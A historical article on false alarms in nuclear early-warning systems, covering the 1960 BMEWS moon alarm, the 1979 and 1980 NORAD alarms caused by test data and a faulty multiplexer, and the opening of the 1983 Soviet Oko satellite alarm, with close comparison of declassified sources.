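# False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems

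## How missile warning works and why it produces false alarms

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles in flight and reports them to the people who would order a response. The United States has run one since 1960, and the Soviet Union and later Russia have run their own. Both countries' systems have at times reported attacks that were not taking place, an error called a false alarm or false positive. The opposite error, failing to report a real attack, is called a missed attack or false negative. The best-documented false alarms are those of 1979 and 1980 at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings; the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983; and the alarm that a Norwegian research rocket set off in Russia in January 1995.

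In the early 1960s the US Air Force wanted warning largely to protect its bombers, which are easy targets on the ground but can take off within minutes and turn back if the alarm proves false. A missile cannot turn back, and *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once top-secret history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, treats this as the main difference between what warning could do for bombers and for missiles. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing while an attack is in progress, though American and Soviet usage differ on whether warheads must already have exploded. Both postures entered US war plans during the Carter and Reagan administrations, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute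 that publishes declassified documents.

### From the launch to the command post

Two US senators investigated the warning system after it gave false alerts in June 1980, and much of what the public knows about how it works comes from their report. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traces a warning from the sensors through the computers to the command posts.

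Missile warning starts with infrared sensors on satellites, which can detect the strong infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Computers compare the infrared signature with those of Soviet missiles that the satellites have observed before. The United States launched its first operational satellite of this kind in 1971, as part of the Defense Support Program.

The next warning comes from radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. It detects the missile or warhead itself, so it works even when the motor is not burning. The first radar to detect a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired off the east or west coast would be one of the Pave Paws radars, within minutes of launch. For an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Soviet territory over the Arctic, it would be the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which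 has sites in Greenland, Alaska and England. Another radar, PARCS, would detect ICBMs only towards the end of their flight.

*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history by Ray, describes how the BMEWS search radars in Greenland and Alaska worked. Each projected two flat fans of radar energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would pass through the lower fan and then the upper. Once its motor has stopped, a ballistic missile follows a fixed arc, so a computer can calculate the rest of its path from a few measurements of position and speed. The planners expected to predict the point of impact to within a radius of 300 miles.

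In 1980 the data went to four command posts: NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the post of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and ICBMs; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars fed all four directly. Every other sensor fed only NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays for an SLBM attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, but depended on NORAD alone for a BMEWS report. To check that its lines were open, NORAD sent the other posts a constant stream of filler messages over the circuits that would carry a real warning.

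Missile warning therefore depended heavily on a few computers in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the communications computers there as the most critical part of the whole computer system because every message to or from the outside passed through them. Another set of computers kept a catalogue of all man-made objects in orbit. This catalogue matters for warning because radar detects satellites and spent rocket stages as readily as warheads.

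The equipment has changed since, but the order of events is much the same. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, goes through a partly censored 2011 manual of US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role. In the manual, satellites still report first, ground radars follow, and NORAD's commander decides whether a threat to North America is valid.

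### How much time there is

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. In the worst case, BMEWS alone gave roughly 15 minutes' warning. Wainstein and colleagues estimated that satellites would extend that to perhaps 27 minutes.

SLBMs leave far less warning time. Around 1970, the US coastal radars used to detect them gave three to seven minutes. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false alarm on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the NMCC telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report an SLBM launch off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

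The time a president would have to decide is harder to estimate, because some of the 30 minutes would be needed to confirm the attack and launch missiles in response. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, puts detection by the BMEWS radars at 10 to 15 minutes after launch. A 1975 RAND Corporation study, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that American Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Subtracting both from 30 leaves 8 to 13 minutes to assess the data, reach the president, explain the options and make a decision. Published figures are consistent with this rough estimate. The physicist David Wright, writing in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), gives the president perhaps 10 minutes. Brzezinski assumed three to seven, according to a memoir by Robert Gates quoted in the National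 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). All of these figures assume an ICBM attack. If submarines fired first at Washington and the command posts, the president would have almost no time to decide.

### Why the system uses two kinds of sensor

The main technical defence against error is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should agree before anyone believes a warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, while radars detect the missile as a solid object. Something that causes a false signal in one kind of sensor will usually not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight on a cloud may resemble rocket exhaust in infrared data, but it produces no radar echo on a missile's path.

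Suppose, for illustration, that each of two kinds of sensor gives a false report on one day in 100, and that their errors are independent. Both will then give a false report on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But requiring them to agree also nearly doubles the risk of disbelieving a real attack. If each sensor misses one real attack in 100, the chance that at least one of them misses a given attack is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 in 100.

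The gain from using two kinds of sensor depends on their errors being independent, and for some false alarms they are not. Satellites and radar will both correctly detect a real rocket on a harmless flight, and the error lies only in how the detection is interpreted. A fault in the computers behind the sensors can also put missiles on a screen when no sensor has reported anything. In that case, having two kinds of sensor helps only if someone compares the screen with the raw data. The direct feeds to the command posts made this comparison possible for satellites and Pave Paws.

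In practice, the rule has mostly worked through an absence of warning signals. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the physicist Geoffrey Forden reviews four alarms between 1979 and 1995 and concludes that in three of them people decided not to respond because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) treats this reassurance as the American satellites' most important contribution up to then, though their builders had meant them to raise alarms.

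The order in which sensors report can also suggest that an alarm is false. On 21 June 1978 a computer error at PARCS led the NMCC to open a conference call among senior officers at 4:42 p.m., which ended by 4:49. PARCS comes near the end of the warning sequence, so other sensors should already have detected a real attack. Odom told Brzezinski in a memo, *Daily Report Item* (1978), that this had made an attack very unlikely from the start. The same reasoning is weaker for SLBMs, because only minutes separate the first report from the explosion.

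### Who judges a warning

In 1980 the United States had three levels of conference call for judging a warning, each with more senior people on the line.

A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the four command posts. They held one whenever the data were ambiguous or suggested a possible threat, and for routine reasons such as repositioning a sensor, which could produce odd readings. The conference ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

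If the commander thought a threat was possible, the next level was a threat assessment conference, which brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. They had to identify the kind of threat and order early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. White House staff could hear of it at once. In the 1978 case, the White House communications switchboard joined the call in the same minute it began.

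Only a missile attack conference, the third level, brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened one. The conferences' names have since changed, and the 2011 manual refers to a National Event Conference and a National Threat Conference.

Not every reaction to a warning had to wait for it to be judged at these levels. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer was under instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of missile attack, without waiting for a conference to reach a conclusion. The senators thought this reasonable because the aircraft had very few minutes to escape and starting their engines did not commit anyone to an attack.

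### False alarms against missed attacks

Engineers could eliminate false alarms only by building a warning system that reported nothing. Any sensor that has to pick out missiles from a noisy background needs a threshold, which sets how closely a signal must resemble a missile before the sensor reports it. With a high threshold, sunlight and brush fires rarely trigger a report, but the sensor may miss a faint or unfamiliar missile, while a low threshold catches nearly every launch along with many other things. Better sensors and software can reduce both kinds of error at once, but moving the threshold on a given sensor reduces one only by increasing the other.

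American designers chose to miss as few launches as possible. Hart and Goldwater describe "a continuing problem" in making the satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without swamping officers with irrelevant detections. The designers' choice left duty officers with more detections to assess, and in 1979 they held 78 display conferences on those that might have threatened North America. Screening was stricter in the later stages, where people compared data from different sensors and ruled out most reports.

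Strategic Command still faced this dilemma thirty years later. Its 2011 manual, in a passage Hayes reproduces, describes the relation between doing the job and producing false reports as "adjustable but the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For short-range missiles fired at troops in a war zone, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, under a policy called "assured" warning. A false report there may send some soldiers running to a shelter needlessly. For an attack on North America, the manual requires accurate and unambiguous warning because the response might be nuclear. Hayes takes this to mean that strategic warning must be nearly free of error. That seems right as a description of the aim, but according to the same manual, false reports will always occur.

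### Where false alarms come from

The known cases fall into four groups by source.

- Natural signals: sunlight, the aurora or an echo from a body in space resembles a missile closely enough to get past the filters.
- Real but harmless launches: the sensors correctly detect a rocket, but it is on a test, a training flight or a scientific mission.
- Test data: a simulated attack, meant for training or for checking software, reaches the live displays.
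- Faulty hardware or software: a worn part or a programming error creates or corrupts a message, with no outside event behind it.

A missile launched for training can set off a false alarm. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine force near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, fired four missiles in an exercise. Early in a missile's flight, sensors have tracked only part of its path, so computers calculate a range of possible paths and impact points, which warning officers call a threat fan. Odom's memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that the fan for one of the four missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That was enough to trigger a threat assessment conference, although launches from that area were not unusual.

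GAO's auditors thought that NORAD could have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 that came from test data and a faulty part, but that alarms from unusual objects and trajectories could happen again, since "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". The distinction is useful, though it makes the first kind sound easier to prevent than it is. Someone has to think of a fault before preventing it, and the designers had apparently not thought of what caused the earliest well-recorded false alarm.

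### The moon alarm of October 1960

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US Air Force set out its requirements for BMEWS. The system was to aim for 100 per cent reliability and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's account of these requirements does not mention the moon.

The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations on about 1 October 1960. Planners had meant to pair its search radars with tracking radars, which would follow suspicious objects and so reduce the rate of false alarms. But under a spending limit of $822.7 million, the Air Force postponed the tracking radars, and Thule started with only four search radars. There was also no infrared satellite to check the radar readings against until the first one became operational eleven years later.

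On 5 October the moon rose in front of the radars. They were powerful enough to detect its echo from nearly a quarter of a million miles away, about a hundred times the range at which they were meant to find missiles. The computer processed the echoes, and NORAD's operations centre in Colorado received a level five alarm, the highest at the time.

Two details were inconsistent with an attack. The computer predicted no impacts, though it should have been able to for real missiles. The object was also far too slow, entering the upper fan twenty minutes after the lower one. A missile climbing at several kilometres a second would cover that gap in a small fraction of the time, and twenty minutes is longer than the minimum warning BMEWS gave of an impact.

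Ray writes that NORAD treated the alarm as false because the impact predictions were missing. Wainstein and colleagues add that SAC did the same. Their account differs from Ray's in mentioning echoes in only one of the fans.

Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright writes that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and notes that versions of the story range from calm checking to a "sense of panic". The official histories mention neither the percentage nor any panic. Both are short and were commissioned by military institutions, so they are poor evidence of the mood in the room. They are better sources for what the equipment reported and how the commands responded, and an alarm with no impact points would have been fairly easy to doubt. But they can't show how the officers would have reacted during a week of crisis, or to an object that moved faster.

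Engineers soon kept the moon's echoes out of the computer by improving the radar's gating, which filters out unwanted returns. The radars then produced false reports from electrical interference, caused by vehicles driving near the reflectors and by signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. These reports appeared in only one fan, so NORAD's staff did not take them very seriously. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the generators into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments, which were growing in number, were the next source of false reports and a worse problem, because they crossed both fans, as a missile would.

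A modification in July 1961 stopped satellite data from raising false alarms at Thule and at the Alaskan site, but it did not cover radars built later. In October 1979, a coastal radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the NMCC reported it to Odom as an SLBM launch.

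## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) described the Mount Hebo alarm on the day it happened, 3 October 1979 (the SIOP was the US nuclear war plan). One of three west-coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom thought the duty officer in the Pentagon should strictly have opened a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have put Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the line. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

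Odom was disturbed to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he had minutes left. A few weeks earlier, the PARCS radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was real, but the object was space debris. High confidence apparently meant that the equipment was working and had detected something, not necessarily a missile. Odom could have connected the president instantly, but the data were too uncertain for any confident decision.

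GAO's auditors later blamed the Mount Hebo radar for the alarm of March 1980. This appears to be a mistake, since Hart and Goldwater date the radar incident to October 1979, and Odom attributed the March alarm to the Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands.

### 9 November 1979

Five weeks after the Mount Hebo incident, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that no physical object had triggered. NORAD was introducing a computer system called 427M, and its staff were testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system. Part of the simulation reached the live warning displays.

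The fullest official account is a top-secret memorandum from Brown to President Carter. Odom passed it to Brzezinski on 21 November in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown measured time from the first alarm and gave no clock times.

The simulated attack first appeared on the display in Cheyenne Mountain. The computers automatically sent it on, as designed, to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. Meanwhile, the deputy director for operations at the NMCC convened a threat assessment conference.

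Officers at SAC and the NMCC had direct feeds from some of the sensors, so within sixty seconds they had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. At NORAD, inconsistencies began to emerge after about a minute. The display showed more than 200 SLBMs on their way, but the infrared satellites had reported no launches and the radars had found no SLBMs, though both were working normally.

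The conference participants judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Brown wrote that this made a missile attack conference unnecessary, so nobody brought the president into the call.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. Brown listed both launches among the problems to correct, although he thought the warning system as a whole had worked.

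A second official chronology, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, gives a longer time. It reports that the test data went out for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD assessed that no strategic attack was under way. The two figures need not conflict, because Brown timed the conference's judgement and the Foundation timed NORAD's formal assessment, which could well have come a little later.

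According to a heading in a collection that the National Security Archive published in 2020, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This can hardly be right, because it contradicts Brown and because a finding of attack should have led to a missile attack conference, which had never taken place by October 1980. The most likely explanation is that the heading is missing a "no", since it has the same figure of eight minutes and almost the same phrase as the Air Force chronology. The figure of 1,400 missiles is easier to accept, because Brown's 200 covered only those launched from submarines.

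### Whether nuclear forces went on alert

Brown's memorandum states categorically that nobody activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear force. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing NATO allies, gives the same account.

Several later accounts disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that ICBM crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives a similar account. Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

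Brown is the more reliable source because he was writing in secret to the president within two weeks of the event, and he admitted that fighters and the command aircraft were involved and that several errors were made. In June 1980 he told Carter that bomber crews had started their engines, so he does not seem to have hidden such measures. The telegram adds little independent support, because Pentagon officials had cleared it.

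SAC had standing instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, which is a reason to doubt that 200 missiles on a screen produced no response in November 1979. In March 1980 Odom recorded a change in SAC's readiness over a single stray threat fan. The timing may explain the lack of response. SAC's officers noticed the anomalies within a minute in November, whereas in June 1980 they took about two minutes to send out the crews, so they may have recognized the November warning as false before acting on it. Later accounts may also have confused the November alarm with the June one when they described the bomber crews' response, but without SAC's own log for the day the question is not fully settled.

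### Why "the wrong tape" is misleading

In the popular version of the 1979 false alarm, someone put a training tape into the wrong machine. UPI (2019) reports that a lieutenant colonel accidentally loaded a war-games tape, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that a test disk was loaded into the operational system. The story began with Pentagon press briefings in November 1979.

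The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. The software that simulated the attack was running on NORAD's computers for a legitimate test, and it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Investigators never fully determined how the test data crossed into the live system. General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported in March 1980 that tests could not replicate exactly how a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. He did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

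NORAD was testing software on equipment connected to the live warning system, so the remedy had to go beyond better labels and stricter discipline, which might have been enough if an officer had picked up the wrong tape. NORAD officials had already seen the danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. The officials explained this to Senator Hart when he visited in December 1979.

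Brown's first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and a warning to everyone concerned. He told Carter that this had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Within four months, test data entered the live system as real data twice more, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, the computer of a Pave Paws radar under test took a simulated target for a real one and sent it to NORAD, where staff recognised the error at once. The second case came the next day, during a test of the 427M system. A general was supervising both times.

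### The exchange with Moscow

Soviet leaders learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not before. On 13 November, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance forwarded it that evening, and the text is preserved with Vance (1979).

Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents, and wanted errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was especially worried by reports that neither Carter nor the defense secretary had heard about the alarm. He wrote that the world could find itself on the brink without American leaders knowing.

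Carter's officials disagreed over whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the start of a propaganda campaign and noted that TASS, the Soviet news agency, was already repeating its arguments. NATO was due to decide in December on new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Odom feared that Moscow would use the alarm to turn the public against the missiles, and he wanted a sharp reply.

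Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, wanted none, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Odom's report of this view. In an internal memo (State Department 1979), Shulman wrote that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. He asked whether Americans wouldn't worry if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He also objected to the draft's tone, asking why "we have to be so gratuitously snotty".

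The sharper text went out anyway. According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved it by accident and then did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a mid-level official handed it to the Soviet embassy. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and assured him that US forces were under reliable control, but did not address his demand for an error-free system. The Soviets answered two weeks later that they had raised a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted polemics.

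Odom was probably right that Moscow saw an advantage in the affair. But the Soviet worry was reasonable whatever the motive, and American officials were themselves writing about it in much the same terms. In his draft, Shulman called the concern understandable, then explained that the press accounts were misleading and that the safeguards had worked, and a reply in that tone would have done little harm.

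### 3 June 1980

The 1980 alarms, which had a different cause, began on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the alternate command centre at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later the fault returned and lasted for half an hour. The documents give different times, which the analyst Pavel Podvig has pieced together on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The timings come mostly from a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), and from Brown's report to Carter four days later, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

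| Eastern time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 SLBMs, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's display clears | NORAD gives the all-clear; SAC's crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 2:37 | NMCC: 200 SLBMs | |
| 2:39 | NMCC: 220 ICBMs, all apparently landed already | NMCC opens a missile display conference |
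| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | | NMCC upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

The June 1980 displays were far less convincing than those of November 1979. Forden contrasts the recognisable attack pattern of 1979 with the numbers of June 1980, which changed erratically and differed from one command post to another. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and the command posts' screens did not match. A display showing that 220 missiles had already landed, when nothing had exploded, must have added to their disbelief.

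According to a Pentagon press release read into the record of the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), the right people recognised the signal as false within two to three minutes. If so, it is unclear why the alarm continued for another thirty minutes.

SAC started its bombers' engines partly because it was meant to act before anyone was sure an attack was real. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter that SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s, but had since kept them on the ground and relied on warning to get them off in time. Brown considered engine starts a much milder step than the old airborne patrols.

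The upgrade to a threat assessment conference is harder to justify. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig, writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, calls this "way too generous", since staff at all the command posts already disbelieved the data and could have ended the incident earlier. His criticism seems fair, because a threat assessment conference also signaled forces to protect themselves, so convening one set off further precautions.

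The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post, an aircraft called Blue Eagle. Hart and Goldwater write that it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while Budura puts the launch at 2:51, three minutes before NORAD's formal report. They could both be right if 2:51 was the time of the order, because the crew needed a few minutes to get airborne. Either way, NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2:40. The aircraft stayed up for several hours.

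The president's command aircraft nearly took off too. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown records that the aircraft taxied into position for take-off, but by then the submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens. The senior watch officer there told the crew to hold. No fighters took off this time.

### 6 June and the faulty circuit

Carter asked whether NORAD's two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the displays. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, answered that the systems were connected, though this did not seem to explain the fault, and that the trigger was still unknown as of 5 June.

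NORAD's engineers left the computers in the configuration of 3 June, hoping the error would recur so that they could find its source, and added software to catch it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the software failed to identify it in time. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the NMCC's showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was generating false messages. After 3 June the command posts had set up a permanent telephone link to override such errors quickly, and the link did speed up the rest of the response. The NMCC opened a missile display conference, NORAD reported no confidence in the data, and the call ended four minutes after the first false display. But the stray numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert only after seventeen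 minutes.

There was almost certainly no threat assessment conference on this day, although GAO counts one. Hart and Goldwater do not list one, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote the same afternoon, records that the alarm stayed below that level.

The investigators traced the fault to a multiplexer, a device that took results from NORAD's main computer and formatted them for the lines to the other command posts. It also produced the filler messages that tested those lines. A filler message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failed circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. The 2s went to random command posts and appeared in random parts of the message.

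NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. This made it easier for NORAD to reassure the others, but its staff could not see what SAC was seeing because they had no display of the messages their own equipment was sending out.

The circuit was a 46-cent chip, and press coverage emphasized its price, but the evidence that it caused the false alarms was not conclusive. The multiplexer was certainly the source of the messages, and an outside task force thought it highly probable that this chip was the cause. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of the failure. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the failure in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Podvig also points out that stray 2s do not explain displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles.

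The message design was a more serious weakness than the faulty chip. Chips wear out, and in most equipment a bad one garbles text or cuts the line. But NORAD tested its lines by sending an attack warning with the numbers set to zero, so a bad chip could create a false warning by changing the zeros. No software checked the outgoing message against what the main computer had sent. GAO therefore attributed the June failures to insufficient software checks and said little about the chip.

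Brown was more concerned in private than in public. In his report of 7 June, he told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was very serious. He still believed that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible act, but he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. He recommended being "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

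In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to have an outside commission set up at once, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He suggested James Schlesinger, a Republican former defense secretary, to lead it, partly because the job would keep Schlesinger from criticising the administration that summer. The Pentagon brought in computer experts from industry but kept control of the review.

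On 16 June the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, asked about these alarms too. Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as secretary of state, replied that they created no danger of war because people assessed the signal before any response.

### The call to Brzezinski

The most famous story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff who later ran the CIA. In his 1996 memoir, he retold what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates added that someone had mistakenly put exercise tapes into the computer.

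The tapes point to 9 November 1979, and in 2012 the National Security Archive assigned the story of the night-time call to Brzezinski to that date. But the time of day does not fit. Reconstructions have the November alarm starting at about 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was 10:50 a.m. in Washington. The New York Times report, excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), placed it "yesterday morning", which also suggests that it did not happen in the middle of the night. The newspaper's sources said nobody had thought the alarm urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive suspected them of hiding the call to Brzezinski, but if there was no such call that day, they may have been telling the truth.

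The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the story better. It began at about 2:25 a.m., and the number of missiles on SAC's display rose from 200 to 2,020, close to the numbers in the story. Odom listened to the conference that night and described it as "eerie" in a document that the National Security Archive published in 2020. Kimball seems to have accepted this date. His *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, published by IPS in November 2019, placed the call in 1979, but a version published the next month placed it on 3 June 1980.

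Dating the calls to June also presents difficulties. NORAD had assessed the data as false at 2:40, nine minutes before the threat assessment conference began. If Odom first heard of the alarm through that conference, he should have learned almost at once that the missiles were not real, which makes three increasingly alarming calls unlikely. The released text of the memos that he and Brzezinski wrote in the following days does not mention such a call, though they may have had no reason to mention it because both men already knew about it.

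The call to Brzezinski may well have taken place, most probably on 3 June 1980, with details from other alarms mixed in later. Two possible sources of those details are Odom's own frightening call at four in the morning in October 1979 and the "exercise tapes" of November. The record does not support the common version in which Brzezinski came within a minute of waking Carter during the November alarm. The story is second-hand, was published sixteen years after the events, and is much weaker evidence than the memos written at the time.

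### Repairs and the 427M computers

The most expensive repair after the November alarm was a separate $16 million test site, which the Air Force built in Colorado Springs in response. Its computers were equivalent to those in Cheyenne Mountain, so programmers no longer had to test software on the live system. NORAD had asked for essentially the same thing before the alarm. Officials approved the purchase in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the site began work on 29 September 1980.

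After June, NORAD stopped using the faulty equipment and ran its warnings through a backup computer with different hardware and software. The 427M system returned to normal operation on 6 November 1980, with several changes to the way it sent messages:

- The line test became an ordinary communications message with no field for numbers of missiles.
- New software traced each warning through the system to check that the message going out matched the one that had come in.
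- NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning message went out.

SAC also changed its rules to require its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. Under the more exact test given in Budura's talking paper, SAC would wait until either NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the satellites or Pave Paws had reported missiles directly. Neither condition was met on 3 June, so the crews would have stayed in their quarters under this rule. In a real attack, the rule would cause a short delay when bombers have only minutes to escape.

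Replacing the computers took much longer. GAO had been criticising the 427M system since 1978. NORAD had begun planning it in the 1960s, and by 1981 it had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. It was five years behind schedule and, by the Air Force's estimate, $80 million to $100 million over budget. GAO gave two main reasons. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force contracting offices, only one of them at NORAD, and in 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD, over its protests, to use the standard computers of the military's worldwide command network.

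NORAD's computers were not designed for real-time work, which means processing data as fast as it arrives. Its programmers spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of their software budget, adapting the standard software to do this. NORAD also had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements because the machines lacked the capacity.

GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and unchecked software rather than NORAD's poor computers. It thought a newer computer could have sent the same false messages if its designers had used the same format. Hart and Goldwater thought that slow federal purchasing rules had left NORAD with outdated equipment, and wanted to exempt it from them, but GAO found no connection between the rules and the alarms. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms in the 1990s, traced them to deeper failings in the organisation.

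When Congress returned to the subject in 1985, the Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from the requirement to use the standard computers, but the old machines were still running. Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This was a stronger judgement than GAO had made in 1981, and he did not specify which reactions he meant. He said NORAD had dealt with the particular faults of 1979 and 1980, but "false events have not stopped". NORAD and the other command posts also still processed data differently in some respects, so they could reach different assessments from the same sensor reports. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

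## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began at a sensor, unlike the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which began in computers. A satellite of the Oko system detected a bright infrared signal over an American missile field, and computers near Moscow reported five launches.

### How Oko looked for missiles

Soviet designers planned the Oko satellites in the early 1970s to give earlier warning of a missile attack. According to *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011), a history of the last phase of the arms race, radars alone might not detect incoming missiles until the final seven to ten minutes of flight. The satellites would add another ten or twelve minutes of warning.

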